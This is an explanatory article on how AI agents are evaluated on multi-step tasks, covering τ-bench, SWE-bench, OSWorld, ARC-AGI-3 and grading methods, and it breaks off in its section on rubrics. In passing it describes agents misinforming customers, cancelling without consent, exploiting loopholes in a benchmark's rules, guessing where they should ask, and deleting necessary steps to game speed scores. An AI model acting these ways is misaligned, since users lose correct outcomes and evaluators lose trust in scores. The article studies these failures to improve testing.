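# Evaluating AI agents on multi-step tasks, and how it differs from scoring single answers

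## How does testing an agent differ from scoring an answer?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting on an environment, such as a website, a file system or a company's database, and reading the results. Most current agents consist of a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) and software called a scaffold, which gives the model tools, manages its memory and keeps it running from one step to the next. Evaluating an agent means giving it a task, letting it work, and judging the outcome. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can solve hard problems, such as debugging software, by using tools and reacting to the results over several turns.

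Machine learning has traditionally used a simpler test, the static benchmark. The model answers each of a fixed set of questions once, and a script compares the answers with a key. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, is one example. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that the designer of an agent benchmark must supply an environment and tools as well as a task description, then grade output that may be a program, an edited file or a paragraph of text. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, compare testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

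### One set of refund rules, two tests

A mock airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference. It has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and a rulebook for its service desk. Customers can cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, they can cancel a business-class booking, but they can cancel an economy booking only if they bought travel insurance and are cancelling for health or weather reasons, which the insurance covers.

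A multiple-choice question could ask whether a customer who bought an insured economy ticket three days ago and has since fallen ill may cancel for a full refund. The options might be "yes", "yes, for a fee", "no", and "only with gold membership". The model answers with a letter, the examiner checks it against the key, and the test is over.

Suppose an agent has to handle the same customer. She begins by saying only "I need to cancel my trip to Seattle." The rulebook requires a user ID, a reservation number and a reason, so the agent asks for all three. She gives her ID and mentions that she is ill, but can't find the reservation number. The agent looks up her profile and sees two reservations. It opens the first, which is for Denver, and then the second, which is for Seattle. The Seattle trip is an insured economy booking made three days ago, and no part of it has been flown. The agent sets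 out the details of the cancellation and asks for an explicit yes, which the rulebook requires before any change to the database. She agrees. The agent calls the cancellation tool and tells her that the refund will reach her original payment method in five to seven business days. The agent took seven actions, and knowing the refund rule settled only one of the decisions it had to make.

This run is an illustration, but its rules and tools come from the benchmark, in which a second language model plays the customer. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes 50 airline cases from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

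There is some evidence that the two formats measure different things. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, in a sister benchmark about a retail store. In 55 percent of them, the agent gave a tool the wrong details or told the customer something false or incomplete. In another 19 percent, it dealt with only part of a request. In 25 percent, it misunderstood or ignored the store's rules, and a quiz might have missed even this problem because the agent had access to the rules throughout. The sample is small and the model is long out of date, so the proportions matter less than the kinds of failure, most of which have no counterpart in a multiple-choice test.

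### What the cancellation task adds

The examiner wrote everything the model reads in the quiz, but in the cancellation task, much of what the agent reads depends on its own actions. If it hadn't opened the second reservation, it wouldn't have learned about the insurance. This means an early mistake can carry through the task, so an agent that settles on the Denver booking can follow every later rule and still cancel the wrong trip. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, warns that mistakes can "propagate and compound" as an agent changes its environment and adapts to the results.

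The agent can also get the customer her refund by many routes, whereas the quiz has one right answer. It could have asked for her travel dates instead of opening both reservations, or asked its questions one at a time. In τ-bench, the conversation can vary freely, but each case is designed so that only one final state of the database is correct. Sometimes that is an untouched database, because the rules forbid what the customer wants and the agent should refuse. Designers do not always foresee every route. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking case in τ²-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's rules that served the customer better than the expected solution.

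Some routes to the same result are better than others. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Similarly, an agent that cancels the right booking without waiting for the customer to agree reaches the correct final state in a forbidden way. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the difference as a shift from asking whether an output is correct to asking whether the system behaved correctly over time, given its constraints.

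The quiz produces only a text to judge, while the cancellation task changes a database. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end a run by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists. Agents also sometimes cancel a booking correctly but misinform the customer. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), whose tasks range from rebooking trains to matching invoices, therefore treats both the final state and the truth of the agent's report as what matters. Checking these with a program is harder than comparing letters.

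An agent's results also vary between runs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a static test can also give different results when repeated, but in a multi-step task each small difference affects the steps that follow. In τ-bench, the simulated customer also varies: given identical instructions, it may mention an illness immediately or only when the agent asks. A single run is therefore only one sample from a distribution of possible results, so Yao and colleagues also estimated pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

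Testers also have to pay for each run. One retail run in 2024 cost 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer. About 96 percent of the agent's cost was for text the model read rather than wrote, mainly because the rulebook and tool descriptions are long. Since an agent could in principle go on forever, testers also set a limit, which in τ-bench is 30 actions. A static question needs no limit on actions, although testers do have to limit the amount of text when a model reasons at length before answering.

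Finally, an agent can do harm during a test, whereas a wrong letter on a quiz harms nobody. The airline's cancellation tool does not check the refund rules, so if the agent calls it for an ineligible ticket, the cancellation goes through. According to Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. Testers therefore work in a sandbox, a sealed-off replica of the real system, where, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent can fail and recover without irreversible harm. The score then describes the agent's behaviour in the replica, and how far it carries over to the real system depends on how faithful the replica is.

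### The loop, written out

Researchers describe all this using terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning much older than language-model agents. The definitions below are close to those in Murphy's (2025) textbook-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning*.

| Term | Meaning | In the cancellation task |
|---|---|---|
| State | The condition of the environment, including what the agent can't see | The whole database, plus the customer's private instructions and the conversation so far |
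| Observation | What the agent receives from the environment at a given step | A customer's message, or a record from a tool |
| Action | What the agent does at a given step | A message to the customer, or a call to a tool |
| Policy | The agent's rule for choosing an action, given what it has seen | The behaviour of the model inside its scaffold |
| Trajectory | The full record of observations and actions in a run | The conversation and every tool call, in order |
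| Reward | A number for a step or for a whole run | 1 for a run that passes, otherwise 0 |
| Return | The sum of the rewards in a run | The same 1 or 0 |
| Horizon | The number of steps in a task | Seven in the run above |

Confusingly, Yao and colleagues use "policy" for the airline's rulebook, as most businesses would. In reinforcement learning the word always refers to the agent.

Write g for the goal, o for an observation and a for an action, with a subscript for the step. Before acting at step t, the agent has the history

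hₜ = (g, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ).

It draws an action from its policy π, and the environment returns the next observation:

aₜ ~ π( · | hₜ)

oₜ₊₁ ~ env( · | hₜ, aₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", and the bar means "given". The new action and observation join the history, t goes up by one, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops, the environment ends the run, or the budget runs out. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) and many similar papers write the loop in roughly this form and call it a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees observations but not the state itself. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The same symbols fit very different environments. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026)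 uses the example of WebShop, a simulated online store. There, the observation is a web page with the shopping instruction, the action is a search or a click, and the next observation is the page that loads.

The return often includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A discount favours finishing sooner. Murphy calculates that with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. A test that records only pass or fail at the end doesn't need a discount, which amounts to setting γ to 1.

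Multiplying the draws together gives the probability of any particular trajectory from a given start:

π(a₁ | h₁) × env(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × env(o₃ | h₂, a₂) × …

An agent's true success rate is its average pass-or-fail reward over trajectories, weighted by these probabilities. Half of the factors in each probability come from the environment, so replacing the simulated customer with a more forgetful one may change the success rate even if the agent stays the same.

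A static question has a horizon of 1. The history contains the question, the model samples one answer, and there are no later observations for that answer to influence. Only the first factor, π(a₁ | h₁), remains. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "degenerate" decision process, in the mathematical sense of a limiting case.

A benchmark of a thousand questions is still a thousand one-step tasks, since the answer to question 17 has no effect on question 18. Murphy's overview calls this arrangement a contextual bandit and illustrates it with online advertising. The choice of advert affects whether the visitor clicks, but not which page comes up next. This independence makes static benchmarks convenient, because an examiner can store the questions in a file, shuffle them, or drop half. But nobody can write down the fifth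 observation of the cancellation task in advance, because it depends on the agent's first four actions.

The loop also describes how developers train agents. The two most important families of methods are imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce an expert's actions, and reinforcement learning, which lets the system act for itself and makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

### Long chats, long reasoning and the word "agent"

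In an agent task, the model acts on an environment and observes the results; writing a long answer is not enough. A model may write twenty pages of reasoning before it answers a mathematics problem without receiving any new information from outside. In the notation of *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model writes out its reasoning and then an action at each step, and only the action goes to the environment and brings back a new observation. Twenty pages followed by one answer therefore count as a single step, while stopping on page three to run a program and read the result would make at least two.

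Conversation is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues distinguish text, which they treat as leaving the environment unchanged, from actions that query a tool or change something. By that standard, a fifty-turn chat might contain no environmental actions. Yao and colleagues reasonably count a message to the customer as an action, because her reply is new information and the refund requires her consent. The two groups differ mostly on whether the other speaker is part of the environment. A more useful check is whether anything depends on what the system said. Some older dialogue benchmarks were static despite having many turns, because they tested systems on conversations collected beforehand, where the customer's next line stays the same whatever the system replies.

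The word "agent" has no agreed boundary. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Agents That Matter* that the traditional AI definition, anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, would include a thermostat. A thermostat even fits the loop, since it reads a temperature, switches the heating, and then gets a reading that its own action has changed. They prefer to treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent when its environment is complex, when it pursues goals without instructions on how to reach them, when it needs little supervision, and when the language model decides what happens next instead of carrying out a set step in a fixed program. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, likewise treat generality, the range of tasks and settings a system can handle, as a matter of degree.

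Any list of agents still needs criteria for what to include. Staufer and colleagues required, among other things, write access to a computer and at least three tool calls in a row without human direction. Those thresholds are workable but somewhat arbitrary, as any would be.

The vagueness matters for testing because two teams can both report results for "agents" while measuring quite different abilities. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces this problem partly to the companies' own definitions. OpenAI's definition covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires that the language model direct its own process and use of tools. A refund program that consults a language model at two fixed points would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Testers could use the cancellation task on that program whether or not it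 counts as an agent.

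## Which environments are agents tested in?

Researchers tested agents on games long before they tested them on office work. In 2013, Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a program play old Atari console games. The program sees the screen, chooses among up to 18 joystick moves, and plays until the game ends. Its points in the game are its return. Points from different games are not comparable, because a perfect game of Pong earns 21 while a pinball player can earn tens of thousands. Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2015) therefore rescaled every score against two reference players, one pressing buttons at random and the other a professional games tester:

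normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

If random play earns 200 points in an Atari game and a human tester earns 1,200, an agent with 700 points scores 50 percent because it is halfway between the two. DeepMind's agent scored above 75 percent on 29 of 49 games. By 2020 a successor, Agent57, had beaten the human reference score on all 57 games in the set that had become standard.

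MiniWoB, which Shi, Karpathy and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests agents in a web browser rather than on a game console. It consists of about 100 miniature web pages, each with a short instruction, such as to pick a date or forward an email. The agent has a few seconds to complete the task by clicking and typing. Unlike an Atari agent, which has one goal per game, a MiniWoB agent is given its goal in words, and the goal can change from one attempt to the next. Later benchmarks kept these varying written goals but replaced the miniature pages with full-size software.

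### Code repositories and terminals

SWE-bench (2023) tests whether an agent can repair real programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the set-up. In each task, the agent gets a problem report from a public Python project and the project's code as it stood before a programmer fixed the problem. In a typical scaffold it can search files, edit them and run commands, and the run ends when it submits a change or exhausts its budget. The grader runs tests the agent never saw. Some fail on the old code and should now pass, and others check that the change broke nothing else.

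The best model in the original SWE-bench paper solved about 2 percent of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The top score on that set had reached 80.9 percent by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. Other developers kept reporting scores, and a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from company documents lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5 percent in June. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning the best scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models.

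OpenAI had recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. According to the software company Tessl, it has 1,865 tasks, some of them private. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published that September, still included a section on the benchmark, along with newer coding tests such as FrontierCode and FrontierSWE. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that its November model scored 49.1 percent on the latest version of FrontierCode and 69.9 percent on the latest version of FrontierSWE.

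Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work, including compiling programs, training models, configuring networks, and recovering data. The agent sees only the text of a command line. Each task contains a written instruction, a container (a sealed software environment that starts in the same condition every time), tests, and a reference solution that proves the task is possible, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that, with the benchmark's own scaffold, the agent acts by sending keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open throughout the run.

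The Terminal-Bench team has repeatedly had to replace its tasks. The first release, in May 2025, had 80 tasks. Version 2.0 followed that November with 89, and Snorkel AI reports that the team chose them to keep the strongest models below 50 percent. By June 2026, Mythos 5 scored 88 percent on the corrected version 2.1. Version 3.0 has 74 tasks. The best model in the team's first results scored 34.4 percent on them, and Claude Opus 5 soon scored 43.5 percent, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks and allows eight hours for each. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on it, according to CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1*, a reseller's page that reproduces Anthropic's September table.

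Some failures on these tasks are refusals. In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the testing company Vals AI measured a score of 85 percent on version 2.1 when other Claude models could be used after the safeguards blocked Fable 5.1. Counting the blocked tasks as failures lowered the score to 79 percent.

### Websites and desktops

WebArena (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a shop's management system. The agent reads the page as a screenshot or as a structured list of its elements, then clicks, types, scrolls or switches tabs. A task might be to find a customer's last order and change its delivery address. The run ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches its step limit. A program then checks the agent's answer or the state of the site.

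OSWorld extends this to the whole computer. The agent uses the mouse and keyboard, and it can receive a structured description of what is on the screen, according to Epoch AI's description of OSWorld. The original version (2024) has 369 tasks, each with a script to prepare the computer and another to check the result. People completed 72 percent of the tasks and the best agent completed 12 percent, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. The developers repaired many tasks in July 2025 and called the result OSWorld-Verified. Several models scored above 80 percent on it in 2026, which is higher than the human figure, although the people took the unrepaired version.

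People take a median of about two minutes to complete tasks in the original *OSWORLD*. Its successor, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, picking the right amount out of messy receipts, and tracing the order through an email account and a bank's website. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency before it submits the form. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6 percent of the workflows within 500 steps.

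Newer headline figures are far higher, but they are partial scores, which measure the average share of a workflow's checkpoints that an agent satisfies. Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8 percent when it was finishing one workflow in five. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a partial score of 89.3 percent for Fable 5.2 on part of a revised version, OSWorld 2.1. If checkpoints were equally weighted, an agent that passed 24 out of 27 on every workflow would score 89 percent without finishing any of them. Epoch AI charts full completion for this benchmark, which is a better guide to whether a user could hand over the job.

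OSWorld's desktops run mostly on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, whereas most office workers use Windows and Microsoft Office. Epoch AI suspects that the difference matters little. It argues that if developers train agents mainly on the more popular programs, OSWorld scores may understate how well the agents can use those programs.

### Customers and the open web

τ-bench, the source of the airline cancellation, has 50 airline tasks and another 115 in a retail shop. τ²-bench adds a telephone company whose simulated customers have tools of their own. To restore someone's mobile data, the agent may have to talk the customer through changing a setting on the phone, since it can't change the setting itself.

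GAIA (Mialon and colleagues, 2023) and OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) test agents on the open web. GAIA's 466 questions require several tools, such as a search engine, a spreadsheet reader and a calculator. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a paper identified only by hints about its authors' education and the year it appeared. The agent searches and reads for as long as its budget lasts, then gives a short answer. That answer is graded much as it would be in a static benchmark, since the agent interacts with the web only while finding it.

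People answered 92 percent of GAIA's questions correctly but only 29 percent of BrowseComp's, where they worked without AI help and could give up after two hours. An agent that scores 50 percent is therefore well below people on GAIA but well above them on BrowseComp.

### Research, puzzles and small businesses

OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) tests agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction program. The agent receives the contest's description and data, and has up to 24 hours to build and train its own model and submit a file of predictions. Thousands of people entered the original contests, so their results serve as a human baseline. A run succeeds if it would have earned a medal.

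RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR published the same year, has just seven research problems, such as making graphics-chip code run faster. The score is continuous and depends on how much the agent improves a starting solution. METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but the experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high at 32 hours. The agents ran on 2024 models, so the specific scores are less useful now than the finding that changing the time limit can reverse the comparison with humans.

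The ARC Prize Foundation returned to games in March 2026 with *ARC-AGI-3*. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Its instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The agent isn't told the rules or the aim, so it must experiment to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. There are 135 games, each with several levels, and testers stop an agent once it has used five times as many actions as humans do on a level.

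Agents score higher when they finish a level in fewer actions. Testers divide the number of actions a person needs on a level by the number the agent needs and square the result, so an agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1 percent. The foundation states that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two out of ten members of the public finished each one, so a typical person may well fail some of them.

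ARC-AGI-3 went from unsolved to nearly saturated within the year. No leading model reached 1 percent at launch, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9 percent with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. With the second scaffold, at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

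*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether an agent can stay coherent over thousands of simple sub-tasks. The agent runs a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time. It reads emails, sales figures and its bank balance, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. A run ends when the agent goes bankrupt or reaches its message limit. The score is an amount of money, which has no upper limit, so the benchmark cannot saturate the way a pass rate can.

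*AutoVend* (2026) uses a larger business, with 20 machines in factories, campuses, offices and homes. One warehouse supplies them all, and each visit costs money and takes time. The paper compares agents with a conventional program that restocks according to fixed rules, rather than with people. Four of the five agents did worse than the program. This kind of baseline is cheap and easy to repeat, and a business could choose the program over the agent.

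### How far the scores have moved

| Benchmark | Tasks | Humans | Early agent score | Recent score | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | People wrote every original fix | 33% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 95.5% (June 2026) | Saturated; OpenAI no longer reports it |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public | People wrote every original fix | 23.3% | 80.3% (June 2026) | OpenAI has retracted its recommendation |
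| Terminal-Bench | 66 in version 4.0 | No baseline | 34.4% (version 3.0) | 55.8% (version 4.0, September 2026) | In use |
| WebArena | 812 | 78% | 14% (GPT-4, 2023) | 67% on a corrected version (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | Fading from use |
| OSWorld | 369 | 72% | 12% | 85% on OSWorld-Verified (R&D World, June 2026) | Nearly saturated |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | Median of 1.6 hours per task | 20.6% complete, 54.8% partial | 77.9% partial (CometAPI, September 2026) | In use |
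| τ-bench | 165 | No baseline | 61% retail, 35% airline (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.7% on τ²-bench's telephone tasks (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | Telephone tasks saturated |
| GAIA | 466 | 92% | 15% (GPT-4 with plugins, 2023) | About 75% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025) | Fading from use |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 29% | 2% (GPT-4o with browsing, 2025) | 88.0% for one agent, 93.3% for a team (R&D World, June 2026) | Nearly saturated |
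| MLE-bench | 75 | Medal thresholds set by contestants | 17% (o1-preview, 2024) | Just over 60% (early 2026) | Fading from use |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 135 | At least 2 in 10 people finished each game | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the scaffold | Nearly saturated |
| Vending-Bench | 1 business | $844 (one person) | $2,218 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025) | About $8,000 on version 2 (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | Version 2 in use |

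The first and last scores in a row often come from different versions, scaffolds and budgets, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of progress. The table leaves out RE-Bench because its scores are continuous and don't convert simply to a pass rate.

Benchmarks also fall out of use without anyone withdrawing them. The contents list of Anthropic's September system card lists sections on Terminal-Bench 4.0, OSWorld 2.0 and ARC-AGI, but none on WebArena, GAIA, BrowseComp, τ-bench, MLE-bench or Vending-Bench. That is one company's choice, but when developers stop reporting a test, its newest public score gradually becomes a poor guide to what current models can do.

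### Copies and live systems

A test's designers can build a copy of a website or send the agent to the real one. WebArena and OSWorld 2.0 use copies, which start every run in the same condition and let the grader inspect the database behind the page. Nobody loses money if the agent orders the wrong thing. But the designers have to build the copies, and OSWorld 2.0 needed 31. Its designers wanted to avoid changing page layouts and real sites' blocks against bots. An agent doing real work will encounter both, and a score from the copies doesn't measure how well it handles them.

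BU Bench, from the company Browser Use, has 100 tasks on live websites. Claude Fable 5 completed 80 percent of them for $581, according to Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*. If the same model scores 75 percent next spring, the reason may be that the websites changed, not the agent. The Terminal-Bench team had this problem with a task about downloading a YouTube video, and dropped it because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots.

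GAIA and BrowseComp avoid much of the problem by having agents only read the live web and by choosing facts that should stay the same, but they can't prevent people from posting the answers. Terminal-Bench 3.0 also gives agents open internet access. Its designers instruct agents not to search for solutions to the task, and they call this instruction "surprisingly effective". The team still removed two tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 because solutions had become public.

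### Worlds that wait and worlds that move

In ARC-AGI-3, the environment changes only when the agent acts, however long it thinks between moves. This makes runs easy to repeat and keeps slow models from losing on speed, but conditions in office work rarely stay fixed while someone works. OSWorld 2.0 therefore sends some agents new emails or chat messages during a task, to see whether they notice and revise an earlier decision. It reports that missing such messages was one of the agents' main weaknesses. Tests like this also require a decision about what triggers the change. If a message is sent after ten minutes, a fast agent will have completed more of the task by then than a slow one.

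The task set can change too. SWE-bench Verified stayed fixed, which made scores from different years comparable but left its faults in place. Terminal-Bench now changes continually, and its version number shows whether testers can still use earlier results. A new first digit means that everyone must run the tasks again, for example because the time limit changed. A new second digit means that testers can keep the old runs but must grade them again, and a new third digit means that the old scores are still valid.

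Comparisons across versions are therefore risky. Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9 percent on OSWorld 2.0 in September and 83.5 percent on the selected part of OSWorld 2.1 in November. The 5.6-point increase shouldn't count as progress, because the test changed while the model stayed the same.

Resetting matters because testers need many runs from the same starting point. They can reset a container in seconds, but they can't take back a form submitted on a live website or an email sent to a stranger. Terminal-Bench 3.0 also copies the agent's finished files into a second container for grading, so testers can correct a faulty test and grade the same work again without paying for another run. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent itself can often take back a move with the undo key, which makes experiments safer than they are in most jobs, although the undo still adds to its count of actions.

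### Who plays the user?

The simplest simulated user is a script with fixed lines. It costs nothing and never varies, but it can't answer a question that its writer didn't foresee. A language model can answer almost anything, which is why τ-bench and OSWorld 2.0 use one. But it adds randomness and cost, and it may reveal too much or make things up. To reduce these last two risks, OSWorld 2.0 restricts its simulated user's answers to a fixed set of facts for each task. This lets the designers test whether an agent recognises that it needs to ask, and in the launch results, agents guessed instead.

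The choice of model that simulates the user can also affect the score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes OSWorld 2.0 experiments that used the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, for the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator. A model may find its own phrasing easier to follow than another model's or a person's, and as a judge it may miss the same mistakes it makes as an agent. Real people would avoid these problems, but they are slow and expensive, and each would have a different conversation with the agent.

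## How does a grader decide that the task was done?

When a run ends, a grader can examine the agent's answer, the state of the environment, or the record of what the agent did. Many benchmarks combine several methods. Zhu and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks and found that WebArena uses four methods.

### Matching an answer

The simplest grader compares the agent's answer with a key, character by character. This takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time, but it rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebArena, where a user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies "The closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park" fails, because the key contains only the park's name. Anthropic describes a similar problem with numbers, in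 which a grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. Designers can reduce these errors by allowing a margin on numbers and telling the agent what format to use.

A looser grader checks only whether the key appears somewhere in the reply. It accepts the sentence about Portland, but also "It is not Acadia National Park" and a reply that lists every park in the country. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend handling negations, guarding against lists, and choosing answers that are hard to guess. Neither grader can detect what else the agent did, such as deleting a file while it searched.

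### Comparing the final state

If the task is to change something, the grader can compare the environment with a target after the agent's run. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in τ-bench. The designer writes a sequence of tool calls that solves the task, and running those calls on the starting database produces the target. The grader then checks whether the agent's database matches the target. It doesn't compare the agent's calls with the designer's, so any sequence of calls that produces the same database passes.

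The same method works for websites and desktops. WebArena's graders check the shop's database for an order, and OSWorld's scripts check files, settings and parts of the screen.

The comparison is easy to run but takes work to prepare. The designer has to write the customer's instructions, set up the records, work out the correct calls, and confirm that an agent can reach the target. Mistakes are common. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton HAL's leaderboard, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, including wrong answer keys.

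A single target also assumes that the task has only one right ending. Lù and colleagues imagine a user who wants an agent to find an advert for a Google Pixel phone and post an offer. If two sellers have suitable phones, the grader should accept an offer to either. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, a benchmark of 40 office and household tasks using real email, calendar and file tools, therefore define success with a set of acceptable end states:

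success = 1 if the final state is in the acceptable set, otherwise 0

The designer can list the members of the set or write conditions that every member must meet.

### Grading the cancellation

The airline cancellation shows what such a target contains. The customer has bookings to Seattle and Denver, and only the Seattle trip should be cancelled. Suppose she paid $400 for it by card.

| Record | At the start | Required at the end |
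|---|---|---|
| Seattle booking: status | Not cancelled | Cancelled |
| Seattle booking: payments | $400 charge | $400 charge and $400 refund to the same card |
| Seattle booking: flights, passengers, cabin, bags, insurance | As booked | Unchanged |
| Denver booking | As booked | Unchanged |
| Customer's profile, including her cards and vouchers | As recorded | Unchanged |
| All flights and all other customers' records | As recorded | Unchanged |

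This case has only one acceptable end state. An unchanged database would mean the customer didn't get her refund, and a new voucher in her profile would be compensation she wasn't owed. If she had been equally happy to move the trip to the following month, the designer would have had to add the end states for that too.

Suppose a careless designer checks only that the Seattle booking's status is "cancelled" and that the agent's messages contain the phrase "5 to 7 business days". The agent in the original example left every record correct but wrote "five to seven business days", so it fails. Another agent cancels both trips and gives the refund time in digits, so it passes, although the customer has lost her trip to Denver.

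Accepting both spellings would fix the first error, and comparing the whole database would catch the second. But a full comparison would still miss a false statement to the customer or a cancellation she never agreed to. τ-bench can also check an agent's messages and actions, but Keren and colleagues note that those checks don't count toward the main score on most tasks. An agent that does nothing also passes when it should have refused the request. Zhu and colleagues found this in 38 percent of the airline tasks.

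### Running tests

Graders run the code rather than compare it with a model solution, because many different programs can do the same job. In an example from Anthropic, the task is to fix a login page that admits anyone who leaves the password blank. One test submits an empty password, another submits no password at all, and the repaired page must reject both.

A page that refused every password would pass those two tests, so SWE-bench also reruns tests that passed before the repair. Code passes if it behaves correctly in the cases the tests cover, even if it has faults in other cases. Tests are usually quick to run, but writing enough of them takes skilled work. They can also require something the agent had no way of knowing. Anthropic describes a Terminal-Bench task that requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, although the tests check only one location.

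Unit tests like these check one part of a program at a time. Fuzz testing generates many inputs automatically and compares the program's output with that of a trusted version. The inputs must be able to expose a fault. Zhu and colleagues mention ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

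End-to-end tests operate the finished program as a user would, for example by logging in, filling a basket and paying. They can find faults in how the parts work together, but they are harder to write. They can also give different results for the same code, such as when a page loads slowly.

### Speed, profit and other continuous scores

Some tasks, such as speeding up a program or running the vending business, have no definite end point, so the grader measures a quantity, often against a baseline. If the original program takes 10 seconds and the agent's version takes 8, the speed-up is 10/8, or 1.25. The grader must first test that the output is still correct, because an agent can make a program faster by removing necessary steps. Timings also vary with what else is running on the machine, so testers repeat them.

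A continuous score can separate two agents that would both pass a simple test. But it reflects only the measured quantity, so a program that is faster but unreadable gets full marks.

Converting such a score to a pass or fail requires a threshold, and the agent needs to know exactly what it is. According to Anthropic, some of METR's tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it, which penalised models that followed the instructions.

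### Rubrics and partial credit

A rubric breaks a task into items and gives each a weight. If cᵢ is 1 when the agent satisfies item i and 0 when it doesn't, and the weights add up to 1, then

partial score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

all-or-nothing score = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

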